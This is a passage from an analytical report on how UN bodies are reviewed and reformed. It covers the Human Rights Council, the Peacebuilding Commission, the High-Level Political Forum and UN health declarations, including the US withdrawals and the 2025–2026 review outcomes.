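American participation in the Council has changed with the president. George W. Bush's administration never sought a seat. Barack Obama's administration won one in 2009, hoping to improve the Council from within. In the 2011 debate, its delegate credited the Council with a special session on Syria and a new investigator for Iran, but said that other governments had dismissed an American proposal for contested elections. Donald Trump withdrew in June 2018 over item 7 and the Council's membership. The United States returned under Joe Biden for a term from 2022 to 2024. Trump ended American participation again in February 2025, after that term had expired.

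The second withdrawal went further than the first. The United States had still attended its periodic review in 2020, but in August 2025 it told the UN that it would not attend the next one. Xinhua's *UN urges U.S. to re-engage in human rights review process after no-show* (2025) reported its absence that November. The Council postponed the review for a year, and the United States stayed away again on 10 November 2026. A State Department spokesperson, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *UN body agrees to postpone review of U.S. rights record* (2026), accused the Council of anti-American rhetoric and of failing to condemn the worst abusers. The Council has moved the review to the second half of January 2027, according to Outlook India's *Trump Administration Boycotts UN Human Rights Review, US Assessment Delayed* (2026).

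The Council can do little except wait. Under resolution 60/251 a review requires "the full involvement of the country concerned", and UPR Info (2026) accepts that a review cannot take place in the state's absence. Waiting worked with Israel, which missed its review in January 2013 and attended that October. If waiting fails with the United States, one country will have escaped a process whose main strength was that every government took part, and others may do the same. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the UN human rights chief to present his own update on the United States instead.

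The American absence has done less damage to the Council's other work. Swissinfo reports that in July 2025 members renewed the mandate of the expert on sexual minorities with more support than usual.

### The question of status

When the Assembly created the Council in 2006, it promised to review the Council's status within five years. Many governments hoped to make the Council a principal organ. Supporters of the change argue that human rights should rank equally with peace and development, and that a higher rank would bring the Council more money, more attention to its decisions and more independence from the Assembly.

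Because of its present rank, the Assembly's budget committee considers the cost of the Council's decisions, and the Assembly votes each December on the Council's annual report. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Human Rights Council* (2025) does no more than "take note" of the annual report, a neutral phrase, but seven governments still voted against and 59 abstained. The Assembly's current review of old UN mandates, which may merge or retire some of them, also covers the Council's mandates, according to ISHR's *UN80 member states agree on modalities for review of UN mandates*.

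Making the Human Rights Council a principal organ would require amending the UN Charter, because Article 7 lists the principal organs by name. All five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify the amendment, as they would to change the Charter's obsolete clauses. China is content with the present arrangement and the United States rejects the Human Rights Council altogether, so there is no realistic prospect of that happening.

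The first review ended on 17 June 2011. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay spoke in favour of making the Council a principal organ, but the Assembly kept its status unchanged by 154 votes to four, with Canada, Israel, Palau and the United States against. The Assembly agreed to reconsider the Council's status in ten to fifteen years, so by June 2026 at the latest.

Diplomats in Geneva spent part of that time discussing whether they should contribute to the review. When they met in June 2021, Limon found their positions almost unchanged from two years earlier. China and the Arab states wanted the Assembly to consider only the Council's rank. Brazil, India and Japan wanted an assessment of what the Council had achieved.

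Many of the Council's strongest supporters also preferred a narrow review, because they feared that a broad one would give hostile governments a chance to weaken the Council's investigations. More than 50 organisations made this argument in a March 2026 letter, published by Human Rights Watch as *Civil society views on the 2026 review* (2026). They wanted the Council to become a principal UN organ eventually but conceded that this was unlikely by June. They proposed that the Assembly return to the question in another ten to fifteen years if it kept the Council's present status.

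The Assembly did so on 6 July 2026, about three weeks late and without a vote. The European Union and Uruguay said for the record that they still wanted a principal organ. Russia dissociated itself from two introductory paragraphs, which it said went beyond the question of status. The next review will fall between 2036 and 2041, according to ISHR's *States miss opportunity to strengthen Human Rights Council at its 20th Anniversary* (2026). ISHR had signed the March letter, which also asked that the Council be able to refer crises formally to the Security Council, report only to the full Assembly, and seek legal opinions from the International Court of Justice. These smaller changes need no Charter amendment, and ISHR was still asking for all three after the Assembly's decision.

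## The Peacebuilding Commission

The Peacebuilding Commission is a committee of 31 governments in New York that advises the UN on how to stop countries from falling back into war. Leaders promised it at the 2005 summit, together with a fund and a support office, and the UN created it on 20 December that year, eleven days before the deadline. The founding resolutions required a review after five years, and governments held reviews in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025, so the Commission is a good test of whether regular reviews make a promised body work better.

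### Why peace deals were failing

Some of the worst killing of the 1990s followed a peace agreement. Angola's government and rebels signed one in 1991 and were at war again by the end of 1992. Rwanda's government and rebels signed one in August 1993, eight months before the genocide. When Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed the Commission in 2005, he told governments that roughly half of all countries emerging from war relapsed within five years. Later research put the risk lower, at around 40 per cent over ten years.

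Annan thought that part of the fault lay in how the UN was organised. The Security Council could send peacekeepers, but its attention moved on when the fighting stopped. Development agencies and banks planned for the long term and were slow to arrive. In the meantime, a new government might have to disarm thousands of fighters, pay an army and hold an election with hardly any tax revenue, and no part of the UN was responsible for supporting it throughout. Annan called this a "gaping hole", according to a later review of the Commission included in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 29 June 2015* (2015).

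### The bargain of December 2005

The General Assembly and the Security Council jointly founded the Commission through matching resolutions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1645 (2005)* assigns seven seats to each of three groups: members of the Security Council, members of the Economic and Social Council (which coordinates the UN's development work) and governments elected by the Assembly. Another five seats go to the UN's largest funders and five to its largest suppliers of troops and police.

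A country usually gets onto the Commission's agenda because the Security Council or the Secretary-General asks for advice about it. A government that fears war can also request advice itself, if the Council is not already dealing with its case. The Commission then brings that government together with its neighbours, donors, the senior UN official in the country and institutions such as the World Bank. They try to agree on a plan and find money for it. The Commission ends its work on a country when the foundations of peace seem secure or when the government asks it to.

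Governments gave the new body very little power of its own. It acts only by consensus, and it can do no more than "invite" others to follow its advice. In cases the Security Council is already handling, the Commission's main purpose is to advise the Council "at its request", so the Council can ignore the Commission by not asking. The fund was to depend on voluntary contributions, and the "small" support office was to draw on the UN's existing resources.

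Even so, some governments thought the Security Council had taken too much control. In a nine-minute meeting, the Council founded the Commission and immediately passed a second resolution that gave the Council's five permanent members automatic seats on it. Argentina and Brazil abstained. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, acting concurrently with General Assembly, establishes Peacebuilding Commission* (2005), Brazil's ambassador objected to any permanent membership and wanted the Commission to choose its own agenda.

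Under the review clause, any change that follows a review needs the same procedure as the founding decision, so both the Assembly and the Council must agree. Each permanent member of the Council can therefore veto a reform of the Commission.

### The first countries

Burundi and Sierra Leone joined the Commission's agenda in June 2006, and three other early cases had joined by 2010. The five countries' later histories differ sharply.

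| Country | State of the war | On the agenda from | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Ended in 2002 | 2006 | No return to civil war; power changed hands peacefully in 2007 and 2018 |
| Liberia | Ended in 2003 | 2010 | No return to civil war; power changed hands peacefully in 2018 and 2024 |
| Burundi | Some fighting until 2008 | 2006 | Failed coup and political violence from 2015; more than 400,000 people fled |
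| Guinea-Bissau | Ended in 1999 | 2007 | Coups in 2012 and 2025 |
| Central African Republic | Peace deals in 2007 and 2008 | 2008 | Rebels took the capital in 2013; civil war |

Other differences between the countries probably did more than the Commission to determine why Sierra Leone and Liberia fared better than the others. At their peak, UN peacekeeping forces had about 17,000 troops in Sierra Leone and 15,000 in Liberia. Guinea-Bissau never had a UN force, and the Central African Republic had only a small UN political office when rebels took its capital. Timing also favoured the successes. Liberia had been at peace for seven years when it joined the Commission's agenda, so it had already survived the five years that worried Annan most. The Central African Republic joined while its government was still signing deals with armed groups.

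Five countries are too few for a statistical test. If each had a 40 per cent risk of relapse, the expected number of relapses would be two. If the Commission had halved that risk, which would be a remarkable achievement, the expected number would be one. Chance alone could easily account for a difference of one country.

Case studies can establish narrower points, such as whether a donor gave money because of a Commission plan. In the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 19 July 2010* (2010), three ambassadors who reviewed the Commission's first years concluded that in some cases the new institutions had brought better planning, more inclusive political talks and more effective fundraising "than would otherwise have been the case". If they were right, these improvements count as use, but they don't show that fewer people died.

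The UN's own claims are also mostly about attention and activity. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres credited the Commission with training young people to settle local disputes in Sierra Leone and with keeping attention on Liberia after peacekeepers left in 2018. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Calls for Stronger Prevention, Partnerships as Peacebuilding Commission Marks 20 Years* reports that he also praised it for giving Guinea-Bissau's government and its partners a place to agree on priorities. Soldiers had overthrown that government about two months earlier.

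The fund is easier to evaluate than the Commission, because researchers can compare places that received a project with similar places that did not. *Opting Out* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, credits the fund's quick, flexible grants with helping to bring warring parties into dialogue, and names South Sudan and Haiti among the countries where the fund's speed was valuable. It does not measure how much violence the grants prevented. In June 2026 the UN's peacebuilding office launched an impact evaluation of the fund's projects on the border between Mali and Niger. No known study isolates the Commission's effect on the risk of war.

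### The reviews of 2010 and 2015

The 2010 reviewers, ambassadors from Ireland, Mexico and South Africa, tried to describe what success would have looked like after five years. More countries would have asked to join the agenda, and the Commission's effect on the four countries already on it would have been clearer. The Security Council would have worked more closely with the Commission, and the World Bank and others outside the UN would have considered it important. The reviewers concluded that "this threshold of success has not been achieved".

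They partly blamed a long argument about procedure that had used up the momentum of 2005. They also observed that governments that had fought hard for a seat did not always put the same energy into the work. They thought governments could either recommit to peacebuilding or let the Commission settle into a limited role, and most members said they wanted to recommit.

The governments' response was much milder. In October 2010 the Assembly and the Security Council welcomed the report and asked everyone concerned to take its recommendations forward "within their mandates and as appropriate", according to a United Nations press release. Each government and agency could therefore decide which recommendations applied to it.

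The seven experts who carried out the next review, in 2015, found that the hopes of 2005 had, "if anything, further waned". They cited a survey in which only 20 per cent of respondents thought the Commission was performing effectively. The experts studied five countries, including Burundi, where a crisis broke out during their review.

The experts also argued that the three new bodies could not fill the gap by themselves, because the rest of the UN treated peacebuilding as an afterthought, to begin "only after the guns fall silent". The Security Council, the development agencies and the human rights officials each worked separately. The experts wrote that governments had allowed this to continue and were themselves "part of the problem".

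### Sustaining peace

The experts proposed "sustaining peace", which includes preventing a first war as well as a relapse, instead of treating peacebuilding as a stage that follows a war. The Assembly and the Security Council adopted the idea in twin resolutions in April 2016. This was the largest change to come out of any of the reviews.

The range of countries using the Commission has changed because a government no longer has to be listed among countries recovering from war to get a hearing. São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state that has never had a civil war, was the first country to present a national conflict prevention strategy to the Commission and return with an update, according to the Commission's *Meetings and Activities of the Peacebuilding Commission*. In 2026 the Commission also discussed The Gambia's plans to compensate victims of its former dictatorship, and Commission members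 visited Liberia and the Central African Republic.

The wider role has drawbacks. Meetings on São Tomé take attention away from countries at greater risk, and if São Tomé stays peaceful, nobody will be able to tell whether the meetings helped. Russia's delegate complained in 2025 that the UN was promoting "new, trendy areas" that were easier to report on each year, while countries coming out of war got too little support. The complaint is fair, although Russia has its own reasons to resist outside involvement in prevention.

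The 2020 review added almost nothing. The resulting resolutions had five operative paragraphs, which are the numbered ones where governments decide or request something. *Key Takeaways from the 2025 Review of the UN Peacebuilding Architecture* (2025), in the Global Observatory of the International Peace Institute, a New York research group, calls them "technical rollovers". Most governments thought the 2016 text was still good enough and did not want to reopen its sensitive parts.

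### Compulsory money for the fund

The experts had also proposed in 2015 that the fund be partly financed by assessed contributions, the shares of UN costs that every member must pay. They suggested a "symbolic" 1 per cent of the peace operations budget, which was about $8 billion, so the fund would have received roughly $80 million a year.

Governments took eight years to agree to a smaller sum of $50 million a year, starting in 2025, which the General Assembly approved in December 2023. By the end of 2025 the UN had transferred only $6 million, or 12 per cent of the first year's money, according to Global Observatory's *UN Peacebuilding Week* (2026). The UN was short of cash because members were paying their shares late or not at all. Voluntary contributions and the number of donors had also fallen over the previous three years.

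The fund's managers have responded to the shortage of money by giving priority to places where fighting is already under way, which may leave less for prevention. This is moving the fund away from the idea that governments adopted in 2016.

### The resolutions of November 2025

Egypt and Slovenia led the negotiations for the fourth review, which lasted most of 2025. In November they put three successive drafts under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless somebody objects before a deadline. Governments objected each time. Security Council Report's *Twin Resolutions on the 2025 Peacebuilding Architecture Review* (2025) lists Algeria, China, Iran, Russia, the United States, the European Union and a group led by Australia among those that broke the silence. Algeria's last objection was that the draft didn't mention a statement it had initiated that January.

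On 26 November both bodies adopted the text, the Security Council unanimously and the Assembly without a vote. By then negotiators had removed or weakened much of it:

- They dropped the word "multilateralism", and references to climate change and the UN's development goals.
- At American insistence, they took out references to gender.
- They left out the $50 million decision and called only for "full implementation of relevant resolutions" on financing.
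- They deleted a provision that the Council should make specific requests when it seeks the Commission's advice, because some governments thought this would undermine the Council's authority.
- They did not name the Pact for the Future, to which China and the United States objected, and mentioned the "relevant provisions adopted at the Summit of the Future" instead.

The last change is a poor sign for the Pact. Only 14 months after governments adopted it by consensus, two permanent members of the Security Council objected to naming it in a related text.

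The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2805 (2025)* still contains more than the 2020 text did, with at least 44 actions by Global Observatory's count. Governments asked the Commission to publish a yearly programme of work, follow up on its own meetings and support countries that want a prevention strategy. When a country leaves the Council's agenda, the Council may refer it to the Commission if the country agrees. Governments also encouraged the Commission to track the money it raises for countries, which suggests that it had no reliable total after twenty years.

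Few of these tasks came with money. The phrase "within existing resources" appears ten times, and the support office had lost staff that year. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Peacebuilding and Sustaining Peace* (2025), a summary of a discussion among diplomats and campaigners in Geneva, notes that the resolutions do not fundamentally change the Commission's mandate. In the Assembly, Norway's delegate regretted the lack of agreement on how the Commission should work and warned against letting consensus become "a brake on joint ambitions", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 5 September as International Day of World’s Indigenous Women* (2025).

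Governments also created an annual "peacebuilding week", and that promise has been the quickest to produce results. The first week took place from 22 to 26 June 2026, with more than 50 events in New York and others in 23 countries.

### The United States stops taking part

After voting for the resolution, the American delegate told the Security Council that the fund should rely mainly on voluntary contributions. Six weeks later, on 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered his government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the Peacebuilding Commission and the Peacebuilding Fund. It also lists the UN Democracy Fund and the Chief Executives Board, which endorsed the UN's principles on future generations. According to the American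 Society of International Law, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the bodies in general terms as redundant, badly run, ineffective or contrary to American interests.

The order defines withdrawal from a UN body as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". The Commission's founding resolutions have no procedure for resigning, and permanent members of the Security Council have automatic seats. The Commission's *PBC Members for 2026* therefore still lists the United States, with a note that it "ceased participation as of 7 January 2026".

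The money is in dispute. Donors can stop their voluntary contributions to the fund, but the $50 million a year is a compulsory charge shared among all members. In response to the announcement, Guterres's spokesperson said that contributions to the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets are "a legal obligation under the UN Charter" (United Nations, *UN’s ‘responsibility to deliver’ will not waver*, 2026). The UN cannot collect these contributions by force.

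CSIS expects little immediate damage, because the United States never had a major role in the Commission or the fund, although it had recently become more involved. The longer-term loss may be greater, since American support had helped steady the funding. The United States no longer attends the Commission's meetings, but it can still veto any reform of the Commission through its permanent seat on the Security Council.

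### Whether the reviews helped

Several of the same problems came up in three of the four reviews. The 2020 review is missing from the table because it made so few proposals.

| Problem | 2010 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council makes little use of the Commission | Contact "limited" | Council should ask for advice regularly | Council encourages "more specific requests" |
| Unreliable money | Raising money is urgent | Finance "scarce, inconsistent and unpredictable" | Carry out earlier resolutions |
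| Weak support office | Give it more resources and influence | Strengthen and upgrade it | Strengthen it from existing or voluntary money |
| Results unclear or little known | Improve communications | Few in a survey think it effective | Monitor results and seek more publicity |

Defenders of the reviews can point to gains. Without the 2015 experts, governments might not have adopted the wider idea of sustaining peace, and the fund might still have no claim on compulsory contributions. The fixed review date also kept the subject on governments' agenda. At the same 2005 summit, leaders promised to delete obsolete clauses from the Charter but set no review date, and governments have not acted on that promise.

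But the reviews did much less about the Commission's lack of influence and money. The reviewers described those problems frankly in 2010 and 2015, but the decisions then went to governments, including the permanent members of the Security Council, whose reluctance to seek advice was one of the problems. Those governments had to agree by consensus, and asking the Commission to improve its methods was easier than binding the Council to consult it. The Assembly made its one important decision on money in 2023, between reviews, and in the next review governments could not agree even to mention it.

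The reviews thus improved how the Commission works, but they mostly substituted for a decision on its powers. The next review is due in 2030. Until then, the Commission is supposed to include progress on the 2025 resolutions in its annual report, and in March 2026 its members held an "initial conversation" about how to track that progress.

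## From the Commission on Sustainable Development to the High-Level Political Forum

Governments sometimes respond to a weak UN body by abolishing it and starting again, as they did with the Commission on Human Rights in 2006 and the Commission on Sustainable Development in 2013. The High-Level Political Forum replaced the second commission, and governments now report there on the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims for 2030 that followed the Millennium Development Goals. That commission and the forum came out of summits held in Rio de Janeiro twenty years apart, and they had much the same job. Comparing them is therefore a fair way to see how much a new design can achieve while governments remain free to ignore the result.

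### A compromise from the Earth Summit

At the Earth Summit of June 1992, governments adopted Agenda 21, a non-binding plan for sustainable development, which means meeting the needs of people now alive without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. Its 40 chapters covered subjects from deserts to toxic waste. The Commission on Sustainable Development, set up to check whether governments were carrying out the plan, was a compromise. Dodds (2013), who attended the summit and every session of the commission, recalls in *Commission on Sustainable Development* that Britain and the United States in particular wanted no UN institution for this, while Norway, some developing countries and Maurice Strong, the Canadian who ran the summit, wanted a more ambitious reform.

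The Commission on Sustainable Development had 53 member governments, elected by the Economic and Social Council, and could review, discuss and recommend. It had no money for projects and no authority over the World Bank or national finance ministries, although Agenda 21 depended heavily on both.

The commission was most useful in its early years, when it started talks that other bodies continued. A panel on forests that it set up in 1995 led to the UN Forum on Forests, and its 1999 session led the General Assembly to begin yearly consultations on the oceans. It also gave women's organisations, farmers, trade unions, scientists and other outside groups unusually good access to its meetings. IISD reported that participants at the commission's last session, in September 2013, unanimously considered this access one of its main contributions. Mohammed Valli Moosa, a former chair, called the commission's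 impact "phenomenal" and recalled that sustainable development had once concerned only environment ministers, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2013). These verdicts were generous, and they came from people who had given years to the commission and were speaking at its farewell.

From 2004 the commission worked in two-year cycles, each on a group of related themes. Governments reviewed progress in the first year and negotiated recommendations in the second. If they failed to agree, the whole cycle produced little, and this happened in two of the four cycles they completed. In 2007 European governments rejected the final text on energy and climate as too weak. The commission then hurt its reputation by electing Zimbabwe's environment minister as its next chair while Zimbabwe's economy was collapsing.

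The second failure came in May 2011. Delegates negotiated through Friday and into the early hours of Saturday, when the chair offered a text for them to accept or reject as a package. They could not agree on it, or even on whether to meet again in June, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2011). The United Nations reported that Pakistan and Nigeria were willing to keep going despite the hour, but too few others were. The session ended with a summary that the chair wrote alone. The package included a ten-year framework on sustainable consumption and production, which governments adopted a year later at Rio+20, so the deadlock was not entirely about substance.

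By then the commission had few defenders. In 2003 it had set its themes for every year until 2017, which left little room to respond to surprises such as the 2008 financial crisis. Participants at the last session wanted more flexibility and a better balance between economic, social and environmental questions. Environment ministers dominated the commission, so it was badly placed to provide that balance.

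### What governments decided at Rio+20

At Rio+20 in June 2012, governments declined to create a High Commissioner for Future Generations but firmly committed to replacing the commission. In paragraph 84 of the outcome document, reproduced in Beijing Review's *IV. Institutional framework for sustainable development* (2012), they "decide to establish a universal intergovernmental high-level political forum". "Universal" meant that every UN member could take part.

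Governments made several other institutional decisions in the same text, most of which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24 September 2013* (2013) lists.

| Decision at Rio+20 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Replace the commission with a universal forum | The forum first met in September 2013 |
| Set up a working group on Sustainable Development Goals | It proposed 17 goals in 2014, and governments adopted them in 2015 |
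| Prepare options for financing sustainable development | A committee of experts reported in 2014 |
| Consider a mechanism for sharing clean technology | Governments launched one in 2015 |
| Open the UN Environment Programme's governing body to all members | A new Environment Assembly first met in 2014 |
| Decide whether to negotiate a treaty on marine life beyond national waters | Governments decided to in 2015, adopted a treaty in 2023, and it took effect in January 2026 |
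| Begin work on measures to complement gross domestic product | Governments were still promising a framework in the 2024 Pact for the Future |

The decision on marine life stands out because governments promised only to decide, yet the process ended in binding law thirteen and a half years later. A UN working group had been discussing the subject since 2006, so Rio+20 did not start the process, but it gave supporters of a treaty a date by which reluctant governments had to answer.

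### How resolution 67/290 built the forum

Before designing the Commission's replacement, the General Assembly asked for a report on what had gone wrong. The UN Secretary-General's *Lessons learned from the Commission on Sustainable Development* (2013) came out in February. Governments only "took note" of it when they settled the details of the new forum in resolution 67/290, the UN General Assembly's *Format and organizational aspects of the high-level political forum on sustainable development* (2013), which they adopted by consensus on 9 July.

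| | Commission | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 53 elected governments, with others as observers | All UN members |
| Regular meeting | A yearly session | Eight days a year, including three for ministers |
| Leaders' meeting | None | Two days every four years, under the General Assembly |
| Result | Recommendations at the end of each two-year cycle | A negotiated declaration every year |
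| Reviews of single countries | No regular system | Voluntary, from 2016 |

The forum has no members or chair of its own. The president of the Economic and Social Council chairs the yearly meeting, and the president of the General Assembly chairs the leaders' meeting. The UN's economic and social department, which had served the commission, staffs the forum. Governments provided hardly any new money. They passed on what remained in the commission's trust fund, invited donations, and agreed that the UN's regular budget would pay for one delegate from each of the poorest countries to travel to the meetings.

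Governments have kept to the timetable. The forum opened four days after the commission closed. Leaders met in 2019 and 2023 and adopted a declaration each time (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024, *Summary of the Summit of the Future and the SDG Moment*). Their next meeting is in 2027. The 2019 summit also led to the SDG Moment, a yearly event at which speakers review progress on the goals.

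### A national review, step by step

When governments adopted the goals in September 2015, they gave the forum the central role in following them up. Its main tool is the voluntary national review, in which a government reports on its own progress. Some governments had already given similar presentations to the Economic and Social Council, which the reviews replaced. A typical review goes as follows:

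1. The government tells the president of the Council that it wants to present at the next forum. No rule fixes how often it should do so.
2. Its ministries and statistical office gather evidence, and they often consult local authorities, companies and campaign groups. The UN suggests a common format, which the government is free to change.
3. The government sends a summary and then the full report to the UN, which publishes both online.
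4. A minister or senior official presents the report in New York in July, often with a film.
5. Other governments and a representative of outside groups ask questions. Presentation and questions together usually take no more than about half an hour.
6. The government goes home and decides for itself what to do next. The forum issues no verdict and no recommendations.

The last step is the main difference from the Human Rights Council's periodic review in Geneva, which ends in recommendations. The government also supplies nearly all the evidence about itself, which it does not do in Geneva.

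Take-up of the reviews has been high, given that they are optional. Governments presented 36 in 2026, bringing the total to more than 400, according to Jungcurt, Davenport and Wagner (2026), in *Summary of the 2026 Session of the High-level Political Forum*. Since the UN has 193 members and only a few non-members have presented, at least about 200 of these must be repeat reviews. In 2019, only seven of the 47 presenters had presented before. The United States is the most conspicuous of the countries that have never presented a review.

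In 2022 a research team led by Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht University, found evidence that the reviews had helped governments copy good ideas from one another. But the team considered the system a weak form of peer learning and found no robust evidence that it had pushed governments into major changes. The team also warned that a poor performer could receive undeserved praise unless other governments and campaigners challenged its account, which is hard to do properly in half an hour.

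### What the goals changed in politics

Biermann's team studied the larger question of whether the goals had changed politics at all. Their meta-analysis in *Nature Sustainability* combines the findings of more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021. The 61 scholars divided into five groups, which looked at global institutions, national politics, coordination between policies, the inclusion of vulnerable people and countries, and the protection of the environment.

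The team looked for three kinds of effect. Discursive effects are changes in how people talk, such as a minister citing the goals in a speech. Normative effects are changes in laws and policies. Institutional effects are new or reorganised departments, committees and programmes. The team called the goals' impact transformative only if all three appeared throughout a political system.

Researchers studying the Sustainable Development Goals found much talk, some isolated reforms, and very little evidence of transformation. Germany encouraged its ministries to coordinate their work on the goals, and the Netherlands set up coordinating bodies. But governments tended to pick goals that suited their existing policies, and there was little evidence that they had reallocated money. Paraguay had adopted its development plan for 2030 a year before the goals existed and never merged the two. Four years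 after agreeing to the goals, South Africa adopted an energy plan under which coal would still supply 59 per cent of its electricity in 2030.

Many of the papers the study reviewed assumed that if a policy matched the goals and came after 2015, the goals had caused it. That assumption exaggerates the goals' influence, which strengthens the study's conclusion that they had little. Other limitations weaken the conclusion. The search relied on a database of mainly journal articles, mostly in English, and data on local government and the poorest countries were sparse. The research also ended in early 2021, so it could not capture reforms that took longer than five years.

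A second study from 2022, by Maya Bogers and colleagues, tested whether the goals had drawn international organisations closer together. They mapped the links between the websites of 276 organisations from 2012 to 2019. After the goals came into effect, the organisations clustered more tightly around their own subjects, the opposite of what governments had intended.

The most recent evidence is a little more encouraging, though much of it comes from governments themselves. Jungcurt and colleagues report that Brazil, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique told the 2026 forum that they use the goals to guide their national budgets. If true, this goes beyond what Biermann's team found, but a government can use a goal as a budget heading without spending more on it. The improvement in statistics is easier to verify. The share of the goals' indicators for which at least half of countries regularly produce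 data rose from 35 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2025. Part of the rise came from statisticians developing methods for indicators that had no agreed method in 2016, but they did this work because of the goals.

### Progress by 2026

The UN told the 2026 forum that 37 per cent of the goals' targets were on track or making significant progress. These include targets on drinking water, electricity, internet access, child deaths and new HIV infections. One target in seven had fallen below its 2015 level, partly because conflict, climate change and population shifts were pushing extreme poverty and hunger back up. The remaining targets, about half of the total, had made too little progress or none.

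These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the promise. Child deaths were already falling quickly before 2015, and a pandemic and several wars have since set back progress that the goals might have helped. No published study has yet compared progress on the Sustainable Development Goals with earlier trends as thoroughly as studies did for the Millennium Development Goals. Such a comparison would also be harder, because there are 169 targets and many had no usable data at the start.

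Aid is one area where governments have plainly gone backwards. It fell by 6 per cent in 2024 and by a further 23.1 per cent in 2025, according to OECD figures that Jungcurt and colleagues cite. Together, the cuts left aid more than a quarter below its 2023 level (0.94 × 0.769 = 0.72). In their 2026 declaration, ministers urged rich countries to scale up their aid and meet their existing commitments.

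### Votes on the declarations

Under resolution 67/290, governments must make "every effort" to reach consensus at the forum. In recent years they have often voted instead.

| Year | Votes on wording | Adoption of the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Paragraph on peace and foreign occupation kept by 122 to 2, with 39 abstentions | Without a vote |
| 2025 | Several, on foreign occupation, conflict, reproductive rights and gender | 154 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
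| 2026 | Reference to moving away from fossil fuels removed; paragraph on conflict kept | By acclamation |

Israel and the United States cast the two votes against the disputed paragraph in 2024, according to *UN forum on sustainable development concludes with renewed commitment* (Global Issues, 2024). In 2025 they opposed the whole declaration, and Iran and Paraguay abstained (United Nations, 2025). The American vote was expected, because the United States had told the General Assembly in March 2025 that it rejected the Sustainable Development Goals, ten years after joining the consensus on them.

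The first dispute of 2026 was about the UAE Consensus, the agreement from the 2023 climate conference in Dubai that countries should move away from fossil fuels. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, proposed deleting the reference to it, arguing that the forum should not single out decisions from the climate talks. The European Union objected that every government had accepted the agreement and that it was essential to climate action. The bloc won the vote, but three of its members, Brazil, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates, then declared that they still supported the agreement.

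Israel then tried to remove a paragraph that links development to peace and asks governments to do more to prevent conflict. It lost the vote and dissociated itself from the paragraph. Several other governments let the declaration pass and recorded their objections afterwards. Russia dissociated itself from the references to gender equality. Japan and Britain distanced themselves from the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries should do more than poor ones to protect the environment. Australia, Canada and New Zealand complained about disruptive behaviour in the negotiations.

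Jungcurt and colleagues do not list the United States among the objectors. This does not necessarily mean it had changed its position, since President Trump's withdrawal order that January also covered the UN department that runs the forum.

### What the forum corrected and what it inherited

The forum solved the problem of membership. Every government can now speak and vote, not only the 53 that sat on the commission. Leaders attend every four years, so sustainable development is no longer left to environment ministers. National reviews also widened coverage, since the commission had no regular way to examine individual countries and nearly every country has now publicly described its record at least once.

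The forum has also avoided a collapse like the one that ended the 2011 session, at least in the last three years, but resolution 67/290 did little to prevent one. In paragraph 9, governments gave the forum's yearly meetings the same rules of procedure as the Council's commissions, which included the Commission on Sustainable Development. Those rules had always allowed votes, but delegates to the commission chose not to hold them, while delegates to the forum do. As a result, a few governments can no longer block the whole text, but a majority can now delete language that every government once accepted, as happened with fossil fuels.

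Like the commission, the forum has lacked influence over money and over other institutions. Biermann's team found that it had not provided political leadership or aligned the work of the UN's agencies, and they blamed a broad and unclear mandate, a shortage of resources and conflicting national interests. The same criticisms could have been made of the commission in 2012. Resolution 67/290 gave governments a chance to address these problems by scheduling a review for the 2018–19 session of the General Assembly, but they finished the review in 2021 without changing the forum's basic design.

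The forum, like the commission, also has no way to tell a government that it is doing badly. Governments chose to make its reviews voluntary and "State-led", even though the Human Rights Council had been running a tougher review for five years when they designed the forum. Some governments still defend that choice. In the 2026 declaration, ministers only encouraged countries to "consider strengthening follow-up" to their reviews, and Paraguay said for the record at the closing meeting that the reviews are voluntary. Governments will have another opportunity to strengthen the reviews in 2027, when they begin to negotiate what should replace the goals after 2030.

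## UN declarations on health threats

One target of the Sustainable Development Goals is to end the epidemics of AIDS and tuberculosis by 2030. Governments have also adopted separate declarations on each of these diseases, on drug-resistant infections and on pandemics. All of these declarations are non-binding, and largely the same health ministries and UN agencies were responsible for carrying them out. The declarations differ mainly in how specific their promises were and whether anyone was ready to fund them.

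| | HIV | Tuberculosis | Drug-resistant infections | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 2001, 2006, 2011, 2016, 2021, 2026 | 2018, 2023 | 2016, 2024 | 2023, 2026 |
| Dated targets | Many since 2001 | Many since 2018 | A few, since 2024 | Almost none |
| Money | Large international funds, now shrinking | Mostly national budgets, far below target | Few national plans have a budget | A small fund and a large estimated gap |
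| Measurement | Regular country reports | Yearly counts of patients | Estimates from patchy data | Governments' ratings of their own readiness |
| Results | Deaths down 57 per cent since 2010 | Treatment close to target, prevention about half | Evidence panel late | Treaty adopted but not open for signature |

### Six declarations on HIV

In June 2001 the General Assembly held a special session on HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. In the Millennium Declaration nine months earlier, leaders had promised only to begin reversing its spread by 2015. At the special session, governments agreed that by 2005, 90 per cent of young people should know how to avoid infection, a fifth fewer babies should catch the virus from their mothers, and annual spending on HIV in poorer countries should reach $7 billion to $10 billion.

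Governments also agreed to debate a progress report every year. UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV, drew up common indicators, and about 186 countries reported on them in 2012, an unusually complete response for voluntary reporting. Governments met the spending target for 2005 but missed most of the others. Fewer than half of the young people surveyed knew how to avoid infection, and only about one in ten pregnant women with HIV received drugs to protect their babies.

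The 2006 declaration left each country to set its own targets. From 2011 governments again agreed on worldwide numbers.

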